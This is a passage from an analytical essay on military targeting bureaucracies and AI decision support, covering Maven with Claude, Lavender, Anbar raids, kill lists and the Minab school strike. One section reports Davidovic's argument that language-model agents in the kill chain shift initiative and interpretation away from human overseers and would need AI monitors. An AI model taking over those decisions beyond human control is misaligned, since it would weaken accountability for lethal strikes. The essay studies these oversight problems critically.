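Language models let users question such a system in ordinary words. Klare reports that Anthropic's Claude joined Maven in late 2024, and that commanders could use the combination to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The combined system could then read damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, as apparently an add-on that coordinates other tools and simplifies the operator's work without directly recommending targets. It also notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than large language models. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and other companies.

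These two accounts differ on whether the model only finds the right menu or ranks the targets. Finding the menu changes little about what an approver can question, but if the model ranks the targets, its interpretation of a word like "important" affects which people come up for attack first.

Much of what the public knows comes from interested parties or at second hand:

| Claim | Where it comes from | What remains uncertain |
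|---|---|---|
| AI reduces some work from hours or days to seconds | US Central Command, on the record | Whether the faster work is as accurate |
| One system takes a commander from target to strike by clicking | Stanley, speaking at Palantir's own conference | How much checking takes place between clicks |
| Forces used Maven with Claude against Iran | Manson's separate reporting; Central Command did not name the system | Which tasks the model performed |
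| People select every target | Pentagon policy, according to Defense One | How long they take and how often they refuse |

RUSI concludes that the degree of human oversight of these functions in Iran remains unclear. The pace of the strikes gives some reason for concern. Central Command said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But that average doesn't measure how long an approver had for each target, because several people could work at once and staff probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

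The school building struck in Minab had been separate from the base for about a decade. Intelligence staff had apparently missed the change, so a slower review of the same record might have led to the same mistake. The evidence therefore does not establish Defense One's claim that the strike shows targeting moving faster than people could validate it.

### When the software decides what to ask

In the systems described so far, engineers generally decide in advance when the software should stop and consult a person. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) considers what happens if an agent built on a language model runs the process. Such an agent takes a goal in plain language, divides it into steps, and uses tools such as databases and drones. It checks the results and continues until it judges the goal met.

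In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells the agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent searches the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a small patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer with its reasons. Older software could hardly do this, because someone would have had to program the goal beforehand.

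She argues that the abilities that make agents useful also move two kinds of decision away from people. The first is initiative. If the evidence about a truck is weak, the agent chooses whether to send another drone, accept lower confidence because of information stored from an earlier case, or ask a person. The second is interpretation. The agent decides what the commander's words require, and how to reconcile a video of four vehicles with a patrol report of a "small convoy". The model may even have to interpret a written rule about when to consult a human.

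Davidovic connects this to the standard of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in draft international texts. People disagree about what that standard means, so she proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must help explain why an outcome occurred. How data are selected and merged largely explains why a force struck one truck and not another. She concludes that if an agent selects and merges the data, human judgement has little effect where it matters most, and a final human signature is "window-dressing".

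She uses an analogy to answer the objection that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor made the decision, we would explain the mistake by looking at what the officer left out. She also argues that monitoring the agent as it works would require another AI system, because its decisions are too numerous and varied for people to monitor.

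The analogy is persuasive about approval, but in it a person does the filtering. The drone pilot in Uruzgan likewise kept the analysts' assessment from the controller, with no agent involved. So commanders have long depended on selections they couldn't inspect, and an STS scholar would add that initiative and interpretation never belonged to the commander alone. Having no person make the selection would be new. Investigators could question the pilot about his choices. They could also question an agent, but its explanation might not match the process that produced the selection.

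Davidovic's conclusion that such agents cannot meet the standard is also too strong as a general claim. An agent could partly meet her minimum, since the commander's instruction to look for a hostage would still explain a good deal. A language model could even let the officer looking at the truck raise more doubts. The officer could ask what evidence suggests that it isn't carrying rockets, a question that a fixed display may have no button for. But the answer would come from the system that made the selection, and might leave out the same things. An independent record of what the agent discarded would help, if the officer had time to open it and someone other than the agent could explain it.

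Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents. Her main example of a system that an agent might one day run is Lattice, a command system from the US company Anduril. She finds no public evidence that a language model runs it now. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic thinks a ban on using them to merge battlefield data would be unrealistic. She recommends testing them in new ways, withholding some controls from the language model, and limiting how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also wants governments to stop treating human judgement as a central safeguard in parts of the kill chain where it can no longer have any effect.

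## How do military organisations produce approvals that decide little?

Ordinary office arrangements, such as splitting up the work, asking for more targets, keeping lists and setting deadlines, can leave an approver with very little to decide, even when staff use no advanced software.

### The pilot who never sees the target

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar then at VU University Amsterdam, works through an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, a recommended weapon and the points to aim at. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target.

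The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to where the bombs can reach the compound, and presses a switch when the computer suggests it. Satellite signals then guide the bombs. The pilot can't see the compound through the cloud, and never gathers intelligence about it or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

This pilot is literally in the loop, since no bomb falls until a person presses the switch. The campaign group Article 36 argues that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, isn't substantive human control. Ekelhof thinks it may be better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions than to ask about the pilot, because control is spread over many people at different stages.

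*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) draws on research that the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned. Ekelhof had unusually good access for an outsider. She spoke with more than fifty practitioners, took part in targeting courses and wargames, and observed exercises. This is good evidence of how people learn and describe the work, though it is less direct than watching real strikes.

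Ekelhof's article follows NATO's six-phase targeting process. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, and a force commander turns their guidance into tasks. Staff then analyse, vet, validate, nominate and prioritise particular targets before other specialists match weapons to them. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, although doctrine often describes intelligence as mere support.

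In a 2017 article that combines history with ethnography, Elish studied how the US Air Force came to divide drone work between continents. Under the "remote split" system, crews near the war zone launch and land the aircraft, crews in the United States fly it in between, and analysts elsewhere watch the video. Elish traces the system back to the sensors and computers of the Vietnam War. She argues that officials first had to accept that they could divide war into separate tasks done through computers, so the system was not simply the next step in technology. She doesn't measure how many mistakes this division causes or prevents.

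Dividing the work means each person takes something on trust. The pilot assumes that the lawyer approved the attack, the lawyer assumes that the analyst identified the building correctly, and the analyst assumes that the database entry is current. This is usually reasonable, because nobody has time to redo everyone else's job. A pilot who second-guessed the intelligence staff from the cockpit would probably add little, and the people who approved the target may have done so carefully. An organisation can therefore control a strike well even if the pilot's approval decides almost nothing. To show that control over the strike is nominal, critics need evidence that the earlier approvals also decide little.

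### A demand for targets in Anbar

The best evidence of this comes from a participant. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) describes six months in 2007–08 at the headquarters of a US special operations task force of about 400 people in Anbar, in western Iraq. He was a Navy reservist on the headquarters staff and was open with his colleagues about being an academic. From headquarters he observed more than 200 raids, which captured more than 300 people. He couldn't make recordings and had to leave out classified details. His job was to coordinate with local tribes, which he acknowledges distanced him from the Navy SEALs, the commandos who ran the task force.

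Lindsay saw the three subordinate units begin with individuals whom informants, Iraqi forces or earlier American teams had named. Headquarters then issued guidance that justified pursuing them. In theory, the commander first decided which parts of the insurgency mattered most, and analysts then looked for the key people in them. Headquarters also kept a "top-ten" list, which it divided evenly among the three units to avoid appearing to favour any of them, although the insurgency was not equally active in all three areas.

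The SEALs wanted raids and put a lot of pressure on the lower-status intelligence staff to supply targets. Staff mostly suppressed their own doubts without being ordered to, partly because finding a target let them share in the hunt. The more time they spent tracking a man, the more valuable he seemed as a target. Suchman reads Lindsay's study as showing a unit that fulfilled a "mandate to produce targets", but this makes the pressure sound more formal than it was in Lindsay's account, where much of it came from status and a wish to belong.

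Doubts about the intelligence were hard to find by the time a proposed raid reached headquarters. Staff who handled intercepts might disguise an intercepted call as an informant's report to protect the source. An analyst might then draw a line between two people on a network chart and label it "associated", which could make a delivery boy look like an insurgent. The target's entry in a PowerPoint file showed the conclusion but left out most of this history.

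The units tended to submit their plans at the last minute, which left headquarters little time and made approval more likely. If headquarters questioned the intelligence, a unit could reply that the raid would build the confidence of its Iraqi partners, a justification that didn't depend on who the target was. When their own commanders wouldn't let them pursue a target, Marine battalions sometimes took it to the task force, which had a separate chain of command and could approve it.

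These approvals did decide some things. Headquarters worried about danger to American troops and about "dry holes", raids that failed to find their target. A dry hole used up scarce aircraft and looked bad in the statistics. But the spreadsheet for tracking missions had no field for the target's name. Lindsay attributes this difference in attention to feedback. Everyone notices a wounded commando, but few people find out that a prisoner was the wrong man, and the SEALs didn't like to consider that possibility.

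The individual approver also seems to have made some difference. According to Lindsay, the task force's previous lawyer looked for reasons to disapprove raids, while the lawyer during Lindsay's deployment looked for ways to approve them, although both held the same post under the same sort of rules. The operators preferred the second lawyer, which suggests that the organisation rewarded approval.

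The case is narrow. Most of the raids were meant to capture people, Lindsay saw no obvious civilian casualty incidents, and he couldn't measure the raids' political effects. He thinks drone strikes may be easier to supervise than raids, because they leave digital records that many officials can review. In his view, the main problem was that a unit that strongly preferred raids could choose its own targets. Information technology made this problem worse but didn't create it.

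### Lists that are easier to lengthen than to prune

The top names on the task force's list were the same at the end of Lindsay's deployment as at the beginning. In *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases*, Weber (2016) looks for a reason in the databases. She works from outside, using published reports, leaked documents and technical literature.

Her main example is the disposition matrix, a database from the Obama years that merged CIA and military lists of people to kill or capture. It matched their names with the means of finding them, including sealed indictments and secret operations. The Washington Post, in a passage reproduced in Mother Jones' *disposition matrix* (2012), reported that the government expected to keep adding names for years, even as its conventional wars wound down.

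Weber argues in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* (2024) that data mining gives officials a reason to merge lists and collect more data. It searches for correlations, such as habits that known suspects share, and more records make more correlations possible. But officials have no precise profile of a terrorist to search for, because governments don't agree on what terrorism is. Analysts who fear missing a suspect therefore set broad criteria, which bring in more people who have done nothing.

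Officials have an incentive to leave names on the list, because removing someone who later carries out an attack would be an obvious mistake, whereas nobody may ever find out that they left a harmless person on it.

Weber's figures show the growth of the FBI's terrorist watchlist more clearly than its errors. The list holds about two million people and has doubled in six years. Tens of thousands of people have complained about being on it, and 98 per cent of them turned out to be false matches, whose names only resembled a listed person's. That percentage shows how easily officials mistake someone for a listed person, but not how many entries are wrong. The watchlist also isn't a kill list, although Weber says it was one source for the disposition matrix.

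Kill lists sometimes get shorter. Truthdig's *Drone Wars* reproduces another passage from the Post, in which the lists "expand and contract with the pace of drone strikes" but never reach zero. But if names come off mainly because drones have killed the people listed, a shorter list is little evidence that anyone reviews the entries.

Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* takes a more favourable view of the bureaucracy. Analysts create a folder on each target, and officials request more intelligence and legal opinions. Unlike a rumour passed between soldiers, this process leaves records that others can use to hold the analysts and officials to account. But the records benefit a person on the list only if someone checks whether the entry is still right, rather than whether the paperwork is complete. An expiry date would help, because the name would drop off the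 list unless someone made a new case for keeping it.

The criteria for listing or attacking people can also loosen. Gusterson's *Drone*, which relies largely on published accounts rather than fieldwork at drone bases, describes an "ethical slippage" in the Obama administration's targeting. Strikes on named leaders partly gave way to strikes on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a suspicious pattern. An official can apply the current standard correctly to every strike even as that standard loosens.

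### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

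According to Weber's summary of the investigation, Lavender held information on nearly everyone in Gaza and marked 37,000 people as militants. The officers said the army treated Lavender's output much like a human decision, although it knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong. They told Abraham that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male.

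At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take roughly 206 hours, or just over five weeks for one person working forty hours a week. A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrong identifications. Both estimates depend on assumptions that the public evidence can't confirm.

| The sum assumes that | It may be wrong because |
|---|---|
| Someone reviewed every marked person exactly once | The army may never have considered some of them for attack, and may have reviewed others repeatedly |
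| Each review took 20 seconds | This was the officers' rough figure, and practice may have varied between units and over time |
| The error rate was the same for the whole list | It reportedly came from a check of several hundred names, and the list changed whenever the army moved the threshold for marking someone |
| Reviewers caught none of the errors | They would have removed any women they noticed, and may have caught other errors too |

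The 3,700 is also not an estimate of deaths, because the army didn't necessarily attack everyone on the list, and strikes on people's homes killed others who were never on it. Some of those counted as wrongly marked reportedly had loose connections to the militant groups.

Even so, the calculation shows why checking a target's sex can catch few of the reported errors. A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass the check, and the reviewer would have confirmed only that he was male, which has almost no bearing on whether he was a militant.

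The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement Weber quotes, it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that information systems are merely tools for its analysts. It denied that Lavender was a kill list and said analysts examine each target independently. It has also said that military lawyers check targets, so a human is always in the loop, but Weber thinks the lawyers probably had very little time for each target.

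The army and the officers contradict each other on important points, but some of their dispute is about wording. An army could call Lavender a database, and call a 20-second look an analyst's decision, without making up any facts. Records of how long reviews took, what evidence the reviewers opened and how many names they rejected would settle much more of the dispute, but the army hasn't published any.

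Weber suggests that officers might have accepted so much of the output because of automation bias and pressure from above to find enough targets. Fitzgerald's *Death by Data* (2025) provides some independent support for the second reason. It quotes an Israeli analyst who compared the work to a factory and said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Weber's explanation of the error rate is more speculative. She presumes that Lavender searched social media with broad criteria, because she sees parallels with American methods.

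Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist who has interviewed veterans of Israeli intelligence units, argued in +972 soon after the investigation that human agency was still central to this kind of warfare. The officers' own account supports her. Although the reviewer may have decided little, by that account others in the army had chosen the threshold, accepted the error rate and decided that a short review was enough.

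### Who gets the time that software saves?

In the same article, Weber reports that the Gospel sometimes produced 50 targets in a day, as many as human analysts used to produce in a year. If lawyers once had a year to review 50 targets, the army would need 365 times as many hours of legal work to give each target the same attention at the new rate. With the same number of lawyers, each target would get 1/365 of the review time it got before.

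Tempo, the pace of operations, therefore removes deliberation only in combination with decisions about how many reviewers to assign and how many targets to pursue. A ten-minute review of all 37,000 people marked by Lavender would have taken about 6,200 hours, which twenty reviewers working eight hours a day could complete in 39 days. Ten minutes is still a short time to decide whether someone should be killed, but it is thirty times as long as 20 seconds. An army could also use faster software to find the same number of targets and spend the time saved checking them.

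Commanders can reasonably answer that the enemy sets much of the pace. If the rocket truck reaches the launch site while a lawyer is still reading, people may die. The ICRC post distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which responds to something unexpected. In a dynamic mission, the pilot may not know what type of target they are attacking. The commanders' argument for speed is strong for moving trucks but weak for a building that will still be there next week. In Anbar, subordinate units also created some of the urgency by submitting their plans late.

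Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, by a defence industry analyst, cites the historian Kevin Baker's point that the aim of producing targets faster than an enemy can respond goes back at least to the Vietnam War. AI has made this much easier to achieve, but it didn't create the demand for it.

A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that Western armed forces can't maintain their present form of oversight at the pace of the strikes on Iran, because they built it for decisions made at human speed. It assumes that they must match that pace to compete with their adversaries. That may be true for fleeting targets, but for others an army could also ask whether it needs a thousand targets in a day. A commander must justify that number by what the strikes are supposed to achieve. According to Forecast International, Shashank Joshi of The Economist sees "operational excellence" in Iran but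 no mechanism connecting the targets to the war's aims.

### Do more stages mean more checks?

Armed forces have a good reply to much of this criticism. A single officer who finds, identifies and attacks a target can make a mistake that nobody else has a chance to notice. If the work passes through an analyst, a weapons specialist, a lawyer and a commander, any of them might notice the mistake and stop the attack.

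Whether military organisations produce approvals that decide little depends on how independent their checks are. Suppose staff propose 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each catch 70 per cent of the errors that reach them. The first reviewer leaves 30 errors, the second nine and the third about three, so dividing the work has made the process far safer.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 errors come from outdated records that all three reviewers treat as fact. The reviewers can still catch most of the other 20, but they will miss the 80 however careful they are. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same file would change almost nothing, but someone with a recent photograph might catch dozens of these errors.

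The strike on the school in Minab looks like this second kind of failure. Forecast International, citing the New York Times, reports that the outdated record came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. US procedure includes a list of protected sites such as schools, a specialist who chooses the weapon, and a lawyer who advises the commander. The specialist and the lawyer could both have done their jobs properly on the premise that the building was military, and the list was no help if nobody knew it was a school. Checking the record against data from another agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, would have been more useful than adding another approval. The analyst thinks Central Command didn't do this, though he calls that somewhat speculative.

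Reviewers can also add something by asking different questions from one another. The War on the Rocks commentary explains that, in British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. The policy adviser might stop a lawful strike because it would wreck ceasefire talks, a risk the lawyer had no reason to consider. But if both rely on the same identification of the target, the second adviser adds no protection against misidentification.

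Captain Cowan's objection in Uruzgan was an independent check because he didn't rely on the drone crew's description, but it failed because it never reached the officer who ordered the strike. A reviewer needs a way to stop the attack, as well as separate evidence and enough time to use it.

Refusal rates would be useful evidence but are easy to misread. A commander who approves 99 per cent of targets may be approving them without scrutiny, or may have excellent staff who remove the bad ones earlier. An outside team could tell which by investigating a random sample of approved targets afresh, without using the original files. If it found many errors that an approver could not have spotted from the files, the armed force would need better evidence at the point of approval, and adding approvers would hardly help.

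## Have precise weapons and machine recognition made the choice of targets more accurate?

When armed forces call a strike accurate, they often mean that the weapon landed where it was aimed. In her 2020 paper on Project Maven, Suchman argues that this confuses hitting the designated point with choosing the right target. A missile can land within a metre of its coordinates and still destroy a school mistaken for a barracks.

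Lucy Suchman builds on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of US nuclear missile guidance. Officials presented the missiles' accuracy as a plain fact. MacKenzie traced how engineers and military organisations had established it, and found uncertainties in the testing that they could never fully remove. But planners aimed these missiles at known military installations, so the question was whether a missile fired from thousands of miles away would reach its target. Suchman turns to campaigns against people who wear no uniform, where a missile that lands exactly where it was aimed may still kill someone who isn't a fighter.

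### Two probabilities

Suppose a force may lawfully attack 80 per cent of the targets it selects, and 95 per cent of its weapons hit the chosen point. If these probabilities are independent, 76 per cent of its strikes (0.80 × 0.95) hit a lawful target. The force could try to raise this share by improving its weapons' guidance or its identification of targets.

| | Hits a rightful target | Hits a wrong target | Misses |
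|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct identification, 95% precision | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 80% correct identification, 99% precision | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1% |
| 90% correct identification, 95% precision | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |

Better guidance raises the share of strikes that hit a correct target by about three percentage points, while better identification raises it by almost ten. Without better identification, that share couldn't exceed 80 per cent even if every missile hit what it was aimed at. Better guidance also slightly increases the share of strikes that hit a wrong target, because fewer of the missiles aimed at wrong targets miss.

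Precision still has value, because a bomb that misses a weapons store may hit the house next door, and a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller charge. But in practice, the chance of hitting a target may not be independent of the chance that it was the right target. A force confident that its missiles won't hit the neighbours might attack in crowded streets it would otherwise avoid, where people are harder to identify.

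The total number of strikes matters as well. A force that carries out 100 strikes with 80 per cent correct identification selects 20 wrong targets. If new software raises correct identification to 90 per cent but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes, it selects 100 wrong targets. An official could truthfully say that targeting had become more accurate even though the number of mistakes had increased fivefold.

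Guidance is also much easier to measure than identification. Engineers can fire a missile at a marked point and measure how far off it lands. To measure identification, someone has to establish who the dead were. Suchman cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on 3,341 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The bureau positively identified 190 of them as children, 534 as other civilians and 52 as high-value targets. It classed the remaining 2,565, about 77 per cent, as "other".

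These figures are compatible with very different rates of correct identification, because fighters could make up anywhere from under 2 per cent of the dead, if nobody in the "other" group was a fighter, to about 78 per cent, if everyone was. Suchman uses the figures against John Brennan, an adviser to President Obama, who said in 2012 that one could argue no earlier weapon had let its users distinguish terrorists from innocent civilians so effectively. Brennan was claiming more than the public evidence could support, though the figures don't prove him wrong.

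### Why Suchman expected Maven to make things worse

Suchman predicted that automated analysis of the kind Project Maven promised "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that already depended on crude profiling. She starts with the labels in Maven's first training set, which consisted of 150,000 images that people had sorted by hand into 38 categories. The Pentagon disclosed little about those categories. An image can show that a vehicle is a pickup but not whose side its driver is on, and Suchman asks what would make something an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of the project.

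Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said in 2017 that drawing a box around an object and attaching its coordinates was "really increasing situational awareness". The box does help an analyst keep track of where the object is, but Suchman objects that it doesn't show whether the object is a threat.

Intelligence officials had proposed filling this gap by looking at behaviour. In 2013 Letitia Long, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted activity-based intelligence. She quoted a contractor's argument that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible", with motion as the first sign. This suits software, which can readily detect changes between video frames. But the drone crew in Uruzgan also took motion as a sign of the enemy when they saw civilian vehicles on a road and reported "tactical movement", and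 a program that learned from their judgement would repeat their mistake much faster.

Machine recognition is also less reliable when targets are rare. Eric Schmidt, the former chair of Google's parent company, told a conference in 2017 that machine learning needs a great deal of data, and that terrorism is too rare to supply it. Even a well-trained program can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 trucks in a district of 10,000 carry rockets, and a program classifies 99 per cent of trucks correctly, whether or not they carry rockets. It will flag nearly all of the 10, along with about 100 trucks without rockets, so only about one flagged truck in eleven will carry them.

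These are good reasons for suspicion, but "can only" is too strong. Software might still improve the choice of targets, even though precise weapons don't. Suchman's claim that there is "no technological solution" is most convincing on whether a person is a fighter, since that requires a judgement about conduct and law. It is less convincing on questions such as whether a building now houses a school, which someone can often check against maps, photographs and public listings.

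### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is the most direct test so far of what happened when the software was deployed. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action, published the analysis on its site in November. It uses the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project to date Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, much earlier than previously known.

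A strike in Syria shows how the software could contribute to a mistake even when it worked properly. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said the three of them were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

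If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and people wrongly treated it as a threat. Without the detection there might have been no attack, so better detection may have led to a worse result. But the software could equally have detected a real attacker approaching the raid, which is why commanders want it. One case isn't enough to tell which happens more often.

Shabibi compares civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in an online register of AI incidents, quotes his main figures. The number of civilians killed rose to at least 79 in the two years after Maven was introduced. The first generation of Maven's models were less than 30 per cent accurate at detection in new terrain.

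Both numbers are hard to interpret. Low detection accuracy could mean that the software missed most vehicles and people, or that it marked many things that weren't there. If it missed things, analysts were roughly where they had been without it. False detections could have added innocent people to the list of possible targets, if anyone acted on them. Operators might also have ignored software that was wrong so often, in which case it would not have caused any change in the number of deaths.

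The bigger difficulty is that the rules had changed nine months earlier, in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The designation reportedly removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the 2017 changes lowered the threshold for drone strikes and the level of command needed to approve them.

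The campaign was already growing before Maven reached Somalia near the end of Trump's first year in office. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* reports a dramatic increase in strikes after the March directive. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, dates a sharp escalation to July 2017. An archived count in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* lists at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, over three times the previous year's total.

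We would therefore expect total deaths to rise from the new rules alone. They could rise even if targeting improved. If the number of strikes tripled and software halved the civilian deaths per strike, total deaths would still rise by 50 per cent. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare similar strikes under the same rules, with and without Maven. They can't do this from public information because the military hasn't disclosed which strikes used it.

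Official casualty figures do little to show whether targeting has become more accurate. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US action there killed between 91 and 167 civilians from 2007 to late 2025, while US forces had confirmed five deaths. (If Shabibi's 79 follows the same counting rules, just two of those years account for most of the deaths in the lower figure, but his count may be broader.) Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. Official figures could then improve even as identification got worse. Oladipo reports that US Africa Command has since stopped giving casualty estimates to reporters, which it says is temporary.

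Other evidence also suggests that the rules governing strikes matter a great deal. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation of 884 air operations, which linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. The investigators calculated that strikes in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president they examined. This counts against the claim that newer technology makes each war safer for civilians, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

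The headline of Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about timing but doesn't show that Maven caused the rise. His more careful claim is that there is no evidence to support advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support his claim. They are also consistent with Suchman's prediction but don't confirm it, because they would probably look much the same if Maven had made little difference.

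### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The fullest account of the strike is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Its main sources are unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

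The officials' account gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Other totals are a little higher. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave more than 165, and *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gave 168. In November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic, gave more than 170. Most of these figures don't conflict, because "more than 150" is a minimum.

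In Suchman's terms, the missiles hit their designated point and somebody had designated the wrong one. Better guidance would have made no difference.

The school stood on land that once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor in March, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Military experts told him that officials would have removed the site from the list if they had identified it as a school.

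They had plenty of opportunity to do so. Commercial satellite images analysed for the September investigation suggest that the school's separate walls and entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school operated openly, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

One US analyst did notice changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database used for targeting. The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Something similar happened to Captain Cowan's objection in Uruzgan, but in the Minab case there were about seven years in which to pass the warning to the people who needed it.

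The accounts of the imagery don't fit together well. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from early 2019 should have shown walls completed by 2017. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the changes without anyone recognising what they meant. Albergotti's sources favour the second explanation, saying that officials failed to recognise subtle changes. If so, newer images alone might not have prevented the mistake.

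### What Maven and Claude contributed

According to the officials, staff fed the site into Maven along with other potential targets, still with its old classification. It "ultimately emerged" as one of the targets recommended for the first day. This leaves open whether the software ranked the site highly, staff chose it from a list, or both. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and check how each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped cut much of this work to several minutes.

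Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about a target, though the officials could not say why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for data quality or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to expect something different from what the contract specifies.

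In this less familiar form of automation bias, the staff apparently took the absence of a warning as reassurance. That is reasonable only if the system would have flagged a problem. They apparently believed that the software was doing a check that its maker says it had no duty to do.

The Pentagon had also removed most of the staff who assessed risks to civilians. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to assess who lived near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear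 whether one would have revealed the school.

Much less is known about Claude, and public reporting hasn't established whether it handled the file on the school. Albergotti describes it as quickly scanning and summarising documents for Maven, and says that language models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. A summary that repeated the old classification could have made that classification look better supported than it was. But it is just as possible that no language model processed the file, and the officials' complaint about excessive reliance on AI concerns Maven.

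### Investigations without a published result

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the administration still tried at first to blame Iranian forces, until weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. A preliminary review in early March found the United States likely responsible, and a full investigation began that month.

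The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress transparency in May. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report. Members of Congress demanded the findings again in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon also delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

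In September, the officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, said in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until after 3 November at the earliest. On 22 November, 72news.ru's summary of The Atlantic said the Pentagon had still not explained the causes. The same day, Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Limits Congressional Oversight of Iran War* (2026) linked to a story whose headline said Iran had begun legal action over the strike, though such a headline is weak evidence on its own.

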